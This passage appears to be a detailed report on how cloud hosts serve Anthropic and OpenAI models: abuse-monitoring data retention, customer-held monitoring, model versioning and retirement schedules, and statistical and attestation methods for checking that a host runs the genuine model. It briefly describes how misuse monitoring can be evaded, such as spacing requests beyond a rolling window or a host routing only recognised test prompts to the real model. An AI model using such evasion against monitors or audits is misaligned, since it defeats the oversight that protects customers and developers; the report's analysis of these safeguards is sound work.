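Large organisations can prevent individual teams from changing the mode. AWS publishes one sample policy that allows only `none`, and another that permits retention by AWS but forbids human review. Either policy makes Fable unavailable.

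### How the other services compare

AWS applies a lighter rule to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. It keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and runs further automated checks on it. OpenAI receives none of the stored content. The policy mentions human review for Fable but not for OpenAI's models. It exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models, and eligible customers can ask AWS to retain none of their traffic.

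This rule exposes much less of a customer's data, but it probably catches less misuse too. If a thief with stolen credentials sends only requests that look harmless individually, the classifier flags none of them and AWS keeps nothing to compare. The difference also shows that not all frontier developers insist on keeping every request.

Anthropic has much more access with Claude in Microsoft Foundry, because it operates the service. Foundry customers set data retention for each Azure subscription, and a customer with zero data retention has to create a separate subscription to use a Covered Model. Anthropic's promise to store retained content on Azure's machines does not cover Fable, because Fable is not available on those machines.

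By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it retains. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The same restrictions apply on Claude Platform on AWS.

On Google Cloud, customers must turn on retention before they can use Covered Models. Under Anthropic's policy, the retained data is stored in Google Cloud, but the policy does not identify who reviews flagged content there. Google's terms may require a longer retention period than Anthropic's 30-day minimum. In June, a Hacker News commenter linked to Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum and reported that Fable required 60 days, but one comment is weak evidence. These arrangements predate the Anthropic-managed option on Google Cloud.

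Microsoft stated in its 2025 privacy documentation for Azure OpenAI that customers' prompts and answers were not available to OpenAI. Microsoft ran its own abuse monitoring, could store content for up to 30 days, and allowed authorised employees to review what its systems flagged. Customers could apply for an exemption from the storage and human review.

| Service | What the operator keeps | Who may read it | Does the developer receive it? |
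|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | No ordinary traffic | Nobody | No |
| Fable on Bedrock, since September 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | No |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No human review described | No |
| Fable on Google Cloud, Google managed | All traffic, at least 30 days | Unclear | Unclear; the data stays in Google Cloud |
| Fable in Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Yes |
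| Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | All traffic, at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Yes |
| GPT models in Azure OpenAI (2025 policy) | Content for abuse monitoring, up to 30 days | Authorised Microsoft staff | No |

The table shows the standard rules, without the exemptions that some customers have obtained.

### The objections to sharing

Farris accepted that retention might help catch new attacks, but complained that customers had paid AWS to stand between them and the developers. AWS, Farris said, had given up this role to have Fable 5 on sale within minutes of Anthropic's announcement. Without that isolation, Farris argued, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

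If Anthropic could read the content, it also became a sub-processor, so customers would have to amend their data-processing agreements, update their lists of suppliers and reconsider the legal basis for each application that used the model. Farris also pointed to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from US companies even when the companies store it abroad.

Among the Reddit comments that InfoQ collected, a German practitioner called the requirement a "deal breaker". Another user, who had health data and a business associate agreement with AWS, asked whether Anthropic would offer one through Bedrock. A third defended Anthropic, saying it wanted the data for safety checks and not for training, but agreed that health and finance companies had a legitimate concern. A few anonymous comments are weak evidence of how common these problems were. Anthropic's own account is stronger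 evidence, because the company had an interest in playing the problems down. In September it acknowledged that many of the enterprises it worked with, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

Farris objected just as strongly to how AWS introduced the change. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. AWS logged that command under a different source from most Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools could miss it. When the model launched, the documentation did not include the sample policy for blocking the command, so security teams had no chance to prepare before colleagues could opt in.

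The `aws_review` mode resolves the main objection, since Anthropic no longer receives the content. A hospital's existing agreement with AWS may well cover this arrangement, though its lawyers would have to confirm that. But the mode does not restore the arrangement that existed before June, when AWS stored no such record and no person could read the traffic. The CLOUD Act concern also remains, because AWS is an American company too and now has 30 days of prompts that it might have to hand over.

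Host review also limits what Anthropic can detect. If an attacker splits a campaign between Bedrock and Foundry, the evidence is split between AWS and Anthropic. AWS can look for patterns across its own customers, but as long as it shares no content, Anthropic cannot combine the two sets of evidence. Anthropic argued for retention on the grounds that misuse can span many sessions and accounts, and the current Bedrock arrangement addresses that concern only within a single cloud.

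### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a further compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps automated monitoring over time but lets the customer hold the data. Prompts and answers can go into the customer's own storage at AWS, Microsoft or Google, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the content.

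Anthropic developed the design with more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define who would hold the data and the keys and when a person could look at the data. For many of these companies, the main difficulty was who would do the reviewing. Their rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

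Each part of the programme is optional. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that customers also now have to staff the queue of alerts. Anthropic or AWS would otherwise do that work.

For customers who can join, this answers most of the objections about custody. It also works well when credentials are stolen, because the customer is the victim and has good reason to act on a warning. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the warning goes to that same customer. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which customers to admit, but it has not explained how much it would learn about warnings that a customer ignores.

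Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape notice, and has not justified the standard 30-day retention period. It is also unclear which company will run the automated checks on Bedrock. AWS has promised automated review without naming the operator. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank keeps the data "while Anthropic operates the detection", but that would require Anthropic's systems to read the bank's content wherever it is stored.

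Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention for their own internal applications. Some companies that build products on Claude can also extend this option to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Real-time classifiers still apply, but nobody can use stored traffic to find patterns across these customers' requests. Anthropic has accepted that gap for large enterprises, even though it cited the theft of enterprise credentials as a reason for retention.

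Not every company that wants the exemption will get it. In October, AWS's *Data retention* referred customers to Anthropic, which managed eligibility for zero retention. By November, AWS had tied the exemption to the new programme and told customers to ask AWS. Filling in the request form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* does not guarantee access. A small firm that Anthropic or AWS turns down must accept the standard retention rules or use a model that is not on the Covered Models list, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

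On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. AWS's policy is then to keep all Fable traffic from these customers for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. AWS said in September that customer-held storage and keys would arrive before the end of the year, but in November it still described both as plans. If they are late and AWS does not extend the exemption, then from 1 January 2027 AWS will store the prompts of a bank that had qualified for zero retention. Anthropic has published no end date of its own, but it describes the option as available "for a limited time" and reserves the right to withdraw it, including for misuse.

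## Who decides which version runs and when it is retired?

Companies usually test an application against one version of a model before relying on it, because another version may respond differently to the same prompt. They then need to know which version is running and how long it will stay available. When the host operates the service, it publishes the retirement dates, which can fall months before or after the model developer's. On Azure, Microsoft can also switch a customer to a newer model while the name the customer uses stays the same.

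### Names, versions and aliases

Customers identify the model in each request. Some identifiers include the date of a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the weights. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*. Customers add a prefix such as `us.` or `global.` to choose where AWS runs the request, which doesn't change the version. On the Google-managed service, the date follows an @ sign, as in `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001`.

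Starting with Claude 4.6, Anthropic stopped putting dates in model identifiers. For example, Fable 5.1 on Bedrock is `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`. An undated name can still refer to a single version. Fable 5.2 has its own identifier, so customers who asked for 5.1 did not start getting 5.2 when it came out.

OpenAI also uses aliases, general names that it points to a snapshot of its choice. For example, the alias `gpt-4-turbo-preview` pointed to the snapshot `gpt-4-0125-preview`, and OpenAI retired the two together, according to a 2025 notice in its *Deprecations*. Customers do not always know how the names relate. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company that used `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after that snapshot was retired. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on the same day, 11 December 2026.

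Azure adds another layer. A customer creates a deployment, chooses a model and version for it, and writes code that calls the deployment. The customer also chooses one of three upgrade settings, which Microsoft defines as follows:

- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`: Azure upgrades the deployment within two weeks after Microsoft names a new default version.
- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`: the deployment keeps its version until that version retires, and Azure then upgrades it.
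- `NoAutoUpgrade`: the deployment keeps its version until retirement and then stops working.

Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default version of an OpenAI model. Customers can switch back to the previous major version until its retirement date.

These upgrades can cross model generations. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on its Standard deployments, which process requests in one region, and upgraded the affected deployments to GPT-5.1. According to its lifecycle guide, Microsoft had not previously offered GPT-5.1 on Standard deployments, so it added the model in eight regions. An application could therefore send the same request to the same deployment after the change and get an answer from a different model.

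A host can therefore move a deployment to another model version under the same name, and Microsoft does so openly. However, Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available version are fixed and that security patches to the serving software do not affect the outputs.

AWS does not migrate customers automatically, so a Bedrock identifier stops working when its model retires. AWS's lifecycle policy contains no promise like Microsoft's that the weights are fixed. Any company that runs inference could technically load different weights under the same model name, even if the name includes a date, and customers would have to test the model's answers to find out.

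### Retirement on Bedrock

AWS changed its retirement rules for models launched on or after 7 September 2026. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, a model is active, legacy or at end of life. Its model card, the page that describes it, normally gives an "EOL no sooner than" date and the length of the legacy period. Most models have a legacy period of six months, and the others have 45 days. The two limits combine:

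earliest end of life = the later of the "no sooner than" date and the start of the legacy period plus its length

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, launched on 8 September 2026, cannot reach end of life before 8 September 2027, and has a legacy period of at least six months, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the legacy period began on 1 January 2027, Astra would stay available until at least 8 September; if it began on 1 June, until at least 1 December. If a model had the same minimum date but a 45-day legacy period, AWS could give notice as late as 25 July and remove the model on 8 September.

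When the legacy period begins, AWS announces the end-of-life date and closes the model to new customers. Existing customers may lose access if they do not use the model for 15 days. This could affect a company that runs the model only for month-end reports or keeps it as a backup. Customers also cannot reserve new capacity for the model or start new fine-tuning, which is further training on their own data. They can still deploy versions they fine-tuned earlier.

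When a model reaches end of life, AWS removes it from every region and requests to it fail, unless the customer has "a private arrangement" with the developer for continued access. AWS does not describe the terms of these arrangements. Since AWS runs the inference, it would presumably also have to agree to keep the model running.

Models launched before 7 September, including Fable 5.1, remain under the earlier policy. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, these models stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months and have legacy status for at least six months. After the first three months of legacy status, a model can enter "public extended access", during which the developer may raise the price. The new policy drops this phase and replaces the general 12-month minimum with the date on each model's card, though Astra's card also gives 12 months.

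It is not entirely clear who decides to retire a model. Anthropic states that the host sets the lifecycle dates on Bedrock. Under the earlier policy, the developer moves a model to legacy status and chooses when extended access begins, and AWS notifies customers of the move to legacy status. These descriptions are consistent if the developer starts the process and AWS sets the minimum notice. The new policy does not specify who moves a model to legacy status.

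### The exception for GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on its own API on 29 September 2026. On Bedrock, AWS applies OpenAI's retirement terms to this model instead of its own. Those terms cover OpenAI's notice period and its right to retire the model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol has no minimum availability date on Bedrock.

AWS gives no reason for the exception, which does not apply to all of OpenAI's models. Astra, which reached Bedrock three weeks before GPT-6.1 Sol's release, has a minimum end-of-life date. GPT-5.6 Sol has one too, and cannot reach end of life before 13 July 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

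OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and it sets no minimum notice for those cases. In an ordinary retirement, OpenAI could give notice on 1 January 2027 and retire GPT-6.1 Sol on 1 July, whereas Astra would have to stay on Bedrock until September.

The difference matters more when OpenAI finds something wrong with the model. AWS's ordinary policy has no safety exception, so a developer that wanted Astra removed in February 2027 would have to persuade AWS or rely on another contract term. Other routes exist, since Fable 5 left Bedrock in June 2026, three days after its launch. For GPT-6.1 Sol, customers know in advance that a safety decision by OpenAI can shorten the notice on Bedrock too, though AWS would still have to carry out the removal.

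OpenAI's six-month minimum notice period is not fully reliable, even without a safety problem. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. If OpenAI does this again, a Bedrock customer who relies on GPT-6.1 Sol has no AWS minimum notice period as protection.

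### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft normally sets a model's retirement date at 18 months after general availability. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and notifies those who still use it at least 60 days before retirement. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because it thinks an earlier choice might no longer be the best one by the time customers have to move. Microsoft grants no extensions. Customers using preview models get at least 30 days' notice and cannot refuse the upgrade.

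Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice, in an "emergency retirement", if the model has compliance or security problems. This resembles OpenAI's exception for GPT-6.1 Sol, except that Microsoft, the host, makes the decision.

Some newer models have shorter lives than the standard 18 months. In June 2026 Microsoft listed retirement dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about 12 months after their release. In the same schedule, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date, but to keep GPT-5 until 6 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models probably allows it to keep GPT-5 longer.

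Claude in Foundry is different because Anthropic runs the inference. Its *Model deprecations* applies Anthropic's retirement dates to Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud. Microsoft's June schedule listed Claude Opus 4.1 until 19 October 2026, although Anthropic retired it on 5 August. Anthropic's date is the better guide because Microsoft cannot answer requests for a model after Anthropic stops running it, even if the model is still in Microsoft's catalogue.

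Google sets the shutdown dates for models on its managed service. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives a shutdown date for each model and limits deprecated models to existing customers. It states no general minimum notice and no emergency exception. Google gave six months' notice for several Claude models but only 32 days for Claude 3 Opus, which it shut down on 1 August 2025. Anthropic kept that model available on its own service for another five months, until 5 January 2026.

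Google may also retire newer models sooner than AWS. In September 2026 Google Cloud promised to keep Fable 5.1 until at least 1 March 2027. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a minimum date of 1 September 2027, six months later. Either cloud may keep the model beyond its minimum date.

### Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic retired both models on its own service well before the hosts did. The table gives each company's notice date, then its removal date.

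| Service | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 28 October 2025; 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026; 20 April 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | 11 November 2025; 11 May 2026 | 23 February 2026; 23 August 2026 |
| Bedrock, first retirement | 30 October 2025; 28 April 2026 | 10 March 2026; 10 September 2026 |
| Bedrock, last regions listed | 10 October 2026; 13 November 2026 | 15 October 2026; 27 November 2026 |

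AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* lists the first Bedrock dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including a 28 April deadline for customers to migrate.

An insurer in Frankfurt that used Claude 3 Haiku through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google would have lost access in stages. Anthropic removed the model from its own service on 20 April 2026 after 60 days' notice, the minimum it promises. The insurer could have kept sending the same prompts through Bedrock, although Anthropic could raise the price there from 10 June. Google stopped serving the model on 23 August, and Amazon stopped serving it through Bedrock in Frankfurt on 10 September.

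Bedrock thus kept the model 143 days longer than Anthropic did. AWS gave 124 more days' notice and started the notice period 19 days later.

A company that used only Anthropic's service could not count on getting the extra time by moving to Bedrock. AWS closed Claude 3 Haiku to new customers in most regions on 10 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic gave notice. Google had closed it to new customers on 23 February. The company might still have been able to use a Bedrock region where the model remained active, such as Canada, but only if its rules allowed it to process data there.

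The last regions also received much less notice than the six-month minimum in AWS's policy. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, Claude 3 Haiku became a legacy model on 10 October 2026, with end of life set for 13 November, 34 days later. The higher-priced phase could begin on the first day instead of after three months. AWS may have treated its March announcement for other regions as sufficient warning, but it does not say so.

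Anthropic set Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November 2026, but AWS plans to keep it on Bedrock until 8 April 2027.

### Stability and older safeguards

Customers have good reasons to want the longer period. A hospital or bank may need more than 60 days to repeat its tests and internal approvals before it can use a replacement. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement forces people to leave models they value and deprives researchers of models they need for long-running studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again. Its commitments on retirement describe a support page it has tried out in the meantime for users who have to switch.

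Part of the developer's case for earlier removal is that a snapshot keeps any weaknesses in its trained refusals for as long as someone runs it. Anthropic defines a legacy model as one that no longer receives updates, so a customer who keeps using one on Bedrock may be relying on safeguards that the developer has stopped improving.

How much danger Bedrock's extra months add depends on the type of harm. Older models are usually less capable, so someone who wants help with a sophisticated cyberattack would gain little from Claude 3 Haiku. The extra months probably matter more for prompt injection, because even a modest model can leak a customer's data if it resists these attacks poorly.

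Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it doesn't present routine retirements as safety measures. So when AWS keeps a model for five more months, it is usually not overruling a judgement that the model is unsafe, and the customer's interest in stability should normally prevail.

If the developer discovers a serious fault in a model months before its scheduled retirement, a narrow exception like the one for GPT-6.1 Sol lets it act without shortening the notice for every other model. The weakness of this exception is that OpenAI does not define "safety or compliance concerns" and decides for itself when they justify a faster timeline. Microsoft's emergency clause has a similar weakness, but there Microsoft decides, and it did not train the model and may know less about the fault. Under either clause, a customer with an essential application needs a second model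 that it has already tested. On Bedrock, the customer would also have to use that second model at least every 15 days once the model's legacy period begins, or risk losing access.

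## How can anyone check that the host is running the developer's model?

A customer who calls Claude through Bedrock gets back text and a model name, and has to trust AWS that the name is correct. Anthropic cannot check directly either, because it has no access to the accounts where AWS runs the model.

A host might have ordinary reasons to run something slightly different. It might quantise the model, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, cutting the amount of reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. The host may also use different serving software from the developer, apply filters that change some answers, or install an update late. There is no public evidence that AWS, Google or Microsoft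 secretly substitutes a cheaper model for Claude or GPT, but a customer would find it hard to tell.

### A statistical test of the answers

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that open models could name their family and developer but rarely their size or precision, and that a hidden instruction could often make one model identify itself as another. Comparing individual answers also fails, because models' output is partly random. Even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

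A tester can instead compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test for this. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted copy of the model and to the host's endpoint, then measures the distance between the two sets of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two separate answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, and y and y′ are two from the host. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over such pairs. So E[k(x, x′)] measures how similar the trusted copy's answers are to each other, E[k(y, y′)] does the same for the host's answers, and E[k(x, y)] measures how similar the trusted copy's answers are to the host's. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the three averages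 are equal and the MMD is zero. If the sources differ, answers from different sources tend to be less alike than answers from the same source, and the MMD rises.

Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "the loan is due in March" and "the loan is payable in May" match in four of six positions, so the kernel's value, k, is 4.

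For example, suppose a tester asks each source ten times to name a colour in one word. The trusted copy answers "red" eight times and "blue" twice, while the host answers "red" twice and "blue" eight times. The kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy's ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 28 are both red and one is both blue, so the average similarity is 29/45, or 0.6444. The host's average is the same. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each source, 32 match, so the average similarity between the two sources is 0.32.

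MMD = 0.6444 + 0.6444 − 2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.649

Chance alone can produce a gap, so the tester also needs a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sources run the same model. To estimate it, the tester pools all 20 answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the MMD. This example is small enough to check every possible split instead. Of the 184,756 splits, 4,252 give an MMD at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.023. With a 5 percent threshold, the tester would conclude that the endpoint behaves differently from the trusted copy.

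If the trusted copy had answered "red" six times and the host four times, the MMD would have been −0.027 (estimates from small samples can fall below zero) and the p-value 0.66, so the tester would have had no evidence of a difference.

### Audits of commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by quantising them or by watermarking their output (hiding a statistical pattern in the text). They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically detected an altered version about three times in four.

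They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each served one of four Llama models from Meta, whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers could run a trusted copy. They set a stricter threshold of 1 percent and repeated each test ten times. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. Three of Amazon Bedrock's four endpoints failed at least one test, while all of Azure's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

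The Bedrock result is over two years old and concerns open models, so it is weak evidence about how AWS serves Claude today. But it shows that a model on a major cloud can differ measurably from the original. At the time, only two of the nine companies, neither of them Amazon, disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

Cai and colleagues found the test less reliable. It detected 8-bit quantisation of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. It worked better on larger models, but did no better than chance when the quantised version answered only a fifth of the requests. It could therefore miss a fault that affects only some requests, like the routing fault of August and September 2025. Cai and colleagues also warned of false alarms, because different serving software can produce a large MMD even with the same weights.

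*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the host and about 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the host's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. According to *AgentProv* (2026), this method detected the substitutions in its trials more often than the MMD test did. However, the tester has to do far more computing, generating about 10,000 answers from the trusted copy for every 100 from the host.

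Text-based tests also work poorly for some applications. An agent's endpoint may return only a structured instruction to use a software tool, with little text to compare. *AgentProv* therefore tests how the model chooses its tools.

The strongest evidence of outright substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three services that resold access to models such as GPT and Gemini without documenting where they got it. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent on a medical benchmark through these services, compared with 84 percent through Google. The audit excluded documented cloud channels such as Azure OpenAI, so these failure rates do not apply to the large clouds.

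Openly advertised hosts can also differ from the developer's service. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, compared six companies that host DeepSeek's open models with DeepSeek's own service. All six differed, while DeepSeek's service passed when the researchers tested it against itself. The size of the difference had little relation to a host's score on a benchmark of hard science questions, so a host can fail the comparison without being noticeably worse at a particular task.

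### Closed models

Customers cannot download Claude or GPT-6 Astra and run a trusted copy for comparison. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research, concludes that for closed models a statistical audit can only compare an endpoint's answers with its own past answers. A bank could save a set of answers on the day it approves an application and repeat the test every week. This could reveal a later change, but it would not show that the endpoint was running the right model on the first day.

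*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this kind of monitoring at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It involves requesting a single token and recording the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible tokens, and it can detect a single step of further training. It works only where the service reveals those probabilities. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and Vertex AI revealed some of them, but Bedrock and Anthropic did not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another low-cost method, which doesn't need the probabilities because it uses only the first token of each answer.

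A customer can also use the developer's own service as the reference, as Zhang's and Wu's teams did. For example, the bank could compare Claude Opus 5.5's answers on Bedrock with its answers on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. If the answers match, AWS's service behaves like Anthropic's on those prompts. The bank would still have to trust that Anthropic's service runs the right version.

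The developer is better placed than any customer to check which model the host is running. It has the original weights and can open an ordinary account with the host, so it can run the full test without seeing other customers' data or entering the host's systems.

### Moonshot AI's checks of its hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes checks of this kind. Anyone can download the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. After complaints that the models used tools unreliably on some services, Moonshot began testing those services and publishing each one's results by name.

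Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model decides to use a tool in the same cases, and whether the resulting instruction, or tool call, has the correct format. For the decisions, it calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. Because answers vary randomly, Moonshot's own service averaged only 76 percent when it repeated the test, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73 percent. The table shows some results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025.

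| Service | Agreement on when to use a tool (F1) | Tool calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 73% | 100% |
| vLLM, open-source serving software | At least 73% | 87.22% |
| Google Vertex AI | At least 73% | 85.76% |
| Together | At least 73% | 84.63% |
| Novita AI | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| Chutes | 68.10% | 83.05% |

Google passed the check on decisions, but about one in seven of its tool calls had the wrong format. That doesn't mean Google had altered the weights, because a host can have the right weights and still serve the model badly. vLLM, which many hosts can use, had a similar error rate. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends newer versions of Kimi's chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Moonshot also advises hosts to update their software and to add a mechanism that forces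 tool calls into the correct format.

Moonshot AI has since widened the checks. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which it published with Kimi K2.6, describes six, including tests of image reading, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose quantisation damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers encounter them.

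Moonshot has an interest in these hosts doing badly because it competes with them, and it uses its own service as the standard for correct results. But it has published the testing software and half of the requests, so a host or customer can repeat much of the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish similar results for the clouds that host their models, though they could run such tests privately.

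### Interpreting a difference

For Claude, a tester also has to separate the model's behavior from the effects of its safeguards. Classifier updates can reach Bedrock late, so identical weights may give different results there and on Anthropic's own service. If the customer's software retries refused requests on Opus 4.8, the tester could wrongly conclude that AWS had swapped the model. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing harmless prompts, turning off guardrails and retries, and setting aside any response the service marks as a refusal. Refusals that the model was trained to give should stay in the comparison because they are part of its own behavior.

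Wu and colleagues point out that text alone cannot show which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. Quantisation, a software bug and a deliberate swap can all produce a low p-value. To find the cause, the developer would need records of which weights and software the host was running, and on a host-operated service only the host can supply them.

A pass is not conclusive either, because a dishonest host could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This is easy if the prompts are published. Testers can make it harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and changing them often, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can catch a host that recognises every test request.

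### Hardware attestation

Attestation checks the software directly instead of inferring it from the model's answers. When a machine starts, its hardware measures the software being loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then verify the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one.

To extend this to secret weights, *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server program that calculates a digest of the weights as it loads them. A digest is a short code that changes if the file changes. The hardware signs the digest along with the measurement of the program. If the developer published the digest of the approved weights, a customer could check that the two digests matched without seeing the weights. The design assumes that the server code is open source because the customer would also need to know that the program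 calculates the digest correctly.

AWS uses attestation for frontier models on Bedrock, but within its own service. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Mantle, which AWS calls its next-generation inference engine for Bedrock. The parts of Mantle that handle weights and run inference rely on signed measurements from a security chip, and AWS installs only software updates with a valid signature. AWS also uses the term "next-generation inference engine" for the engine that runs GPT-5.5, and customers can reach Claude Fable 5 through the Mantle endpoint.

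These controls make it harder for a rogue employee or intruder to change the software. They do not let an outsider check AWS itself, because AWS decides which software to approve and its account of Mantle mentions no signed digest of the weights for customers or developers. AWS does let customers verify machines they rent and configure themselves, including machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025), but Claude on Bedrock doesn't run on those.

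There is even less sign of attestation for frontier models on the other clouds. Microsoft lists a confidential inference service for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but not for GPT. Google Cloud's chips may be an obstacle. Nvidia's recent chips can extend attestation to the AI processor, but Song notes that this protection does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic uses all three types of chip, according to elsiejang1's newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

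Anthropic and OpenAI are both still researching this. Anthropic has published a design for "Confidential Inference", in which servers must prove that they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali called the use of such technology for safety "an open area of exploration". Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues found that running a small Llama model in a protected environment on an Nvidia chip reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3 percent under heavy load, although the first token took 16 percent longer to arrive.

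Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they are still slow. Song needed 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song's default settings also allow a host to skip almost half of the computation, and stricter settings require more GPU time.

A developer can check its host with less computation by using a method called TOPLOC. The host records compact fingerprints of the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The developer then runs the same prompt on its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. The comparison can reveal a change in the weights, the prompt or the numerical precision, while allowing for small differences between machines. The developer already has the weights and can write the test prompts itself, but the host has to agree to produce the fingerprints.

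## Can the developer push an emergency correction?

If Anthropic's tests showed that Claude was answering badly on Bedrock, its engineers could write a fix, but AWS would have to install it because they cannot log in to the machines. On a service that Anthropic operates, such as Claude in Microsoft Foundry, they could also install the fix themselves. Neither AWS nor Google publishes a deadline for installing a developer's urgent fix. The best public evidence of how long it takes comes from a routing fault in August and September 2025 and Anthropic's retraining of a safety classifier in June 2026.

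### Four kinds of correction

A company can correct a deployed model by changing its weights, its safety classifiers, its instructions or the software that serves it. Someone has to build, approve and install each change.

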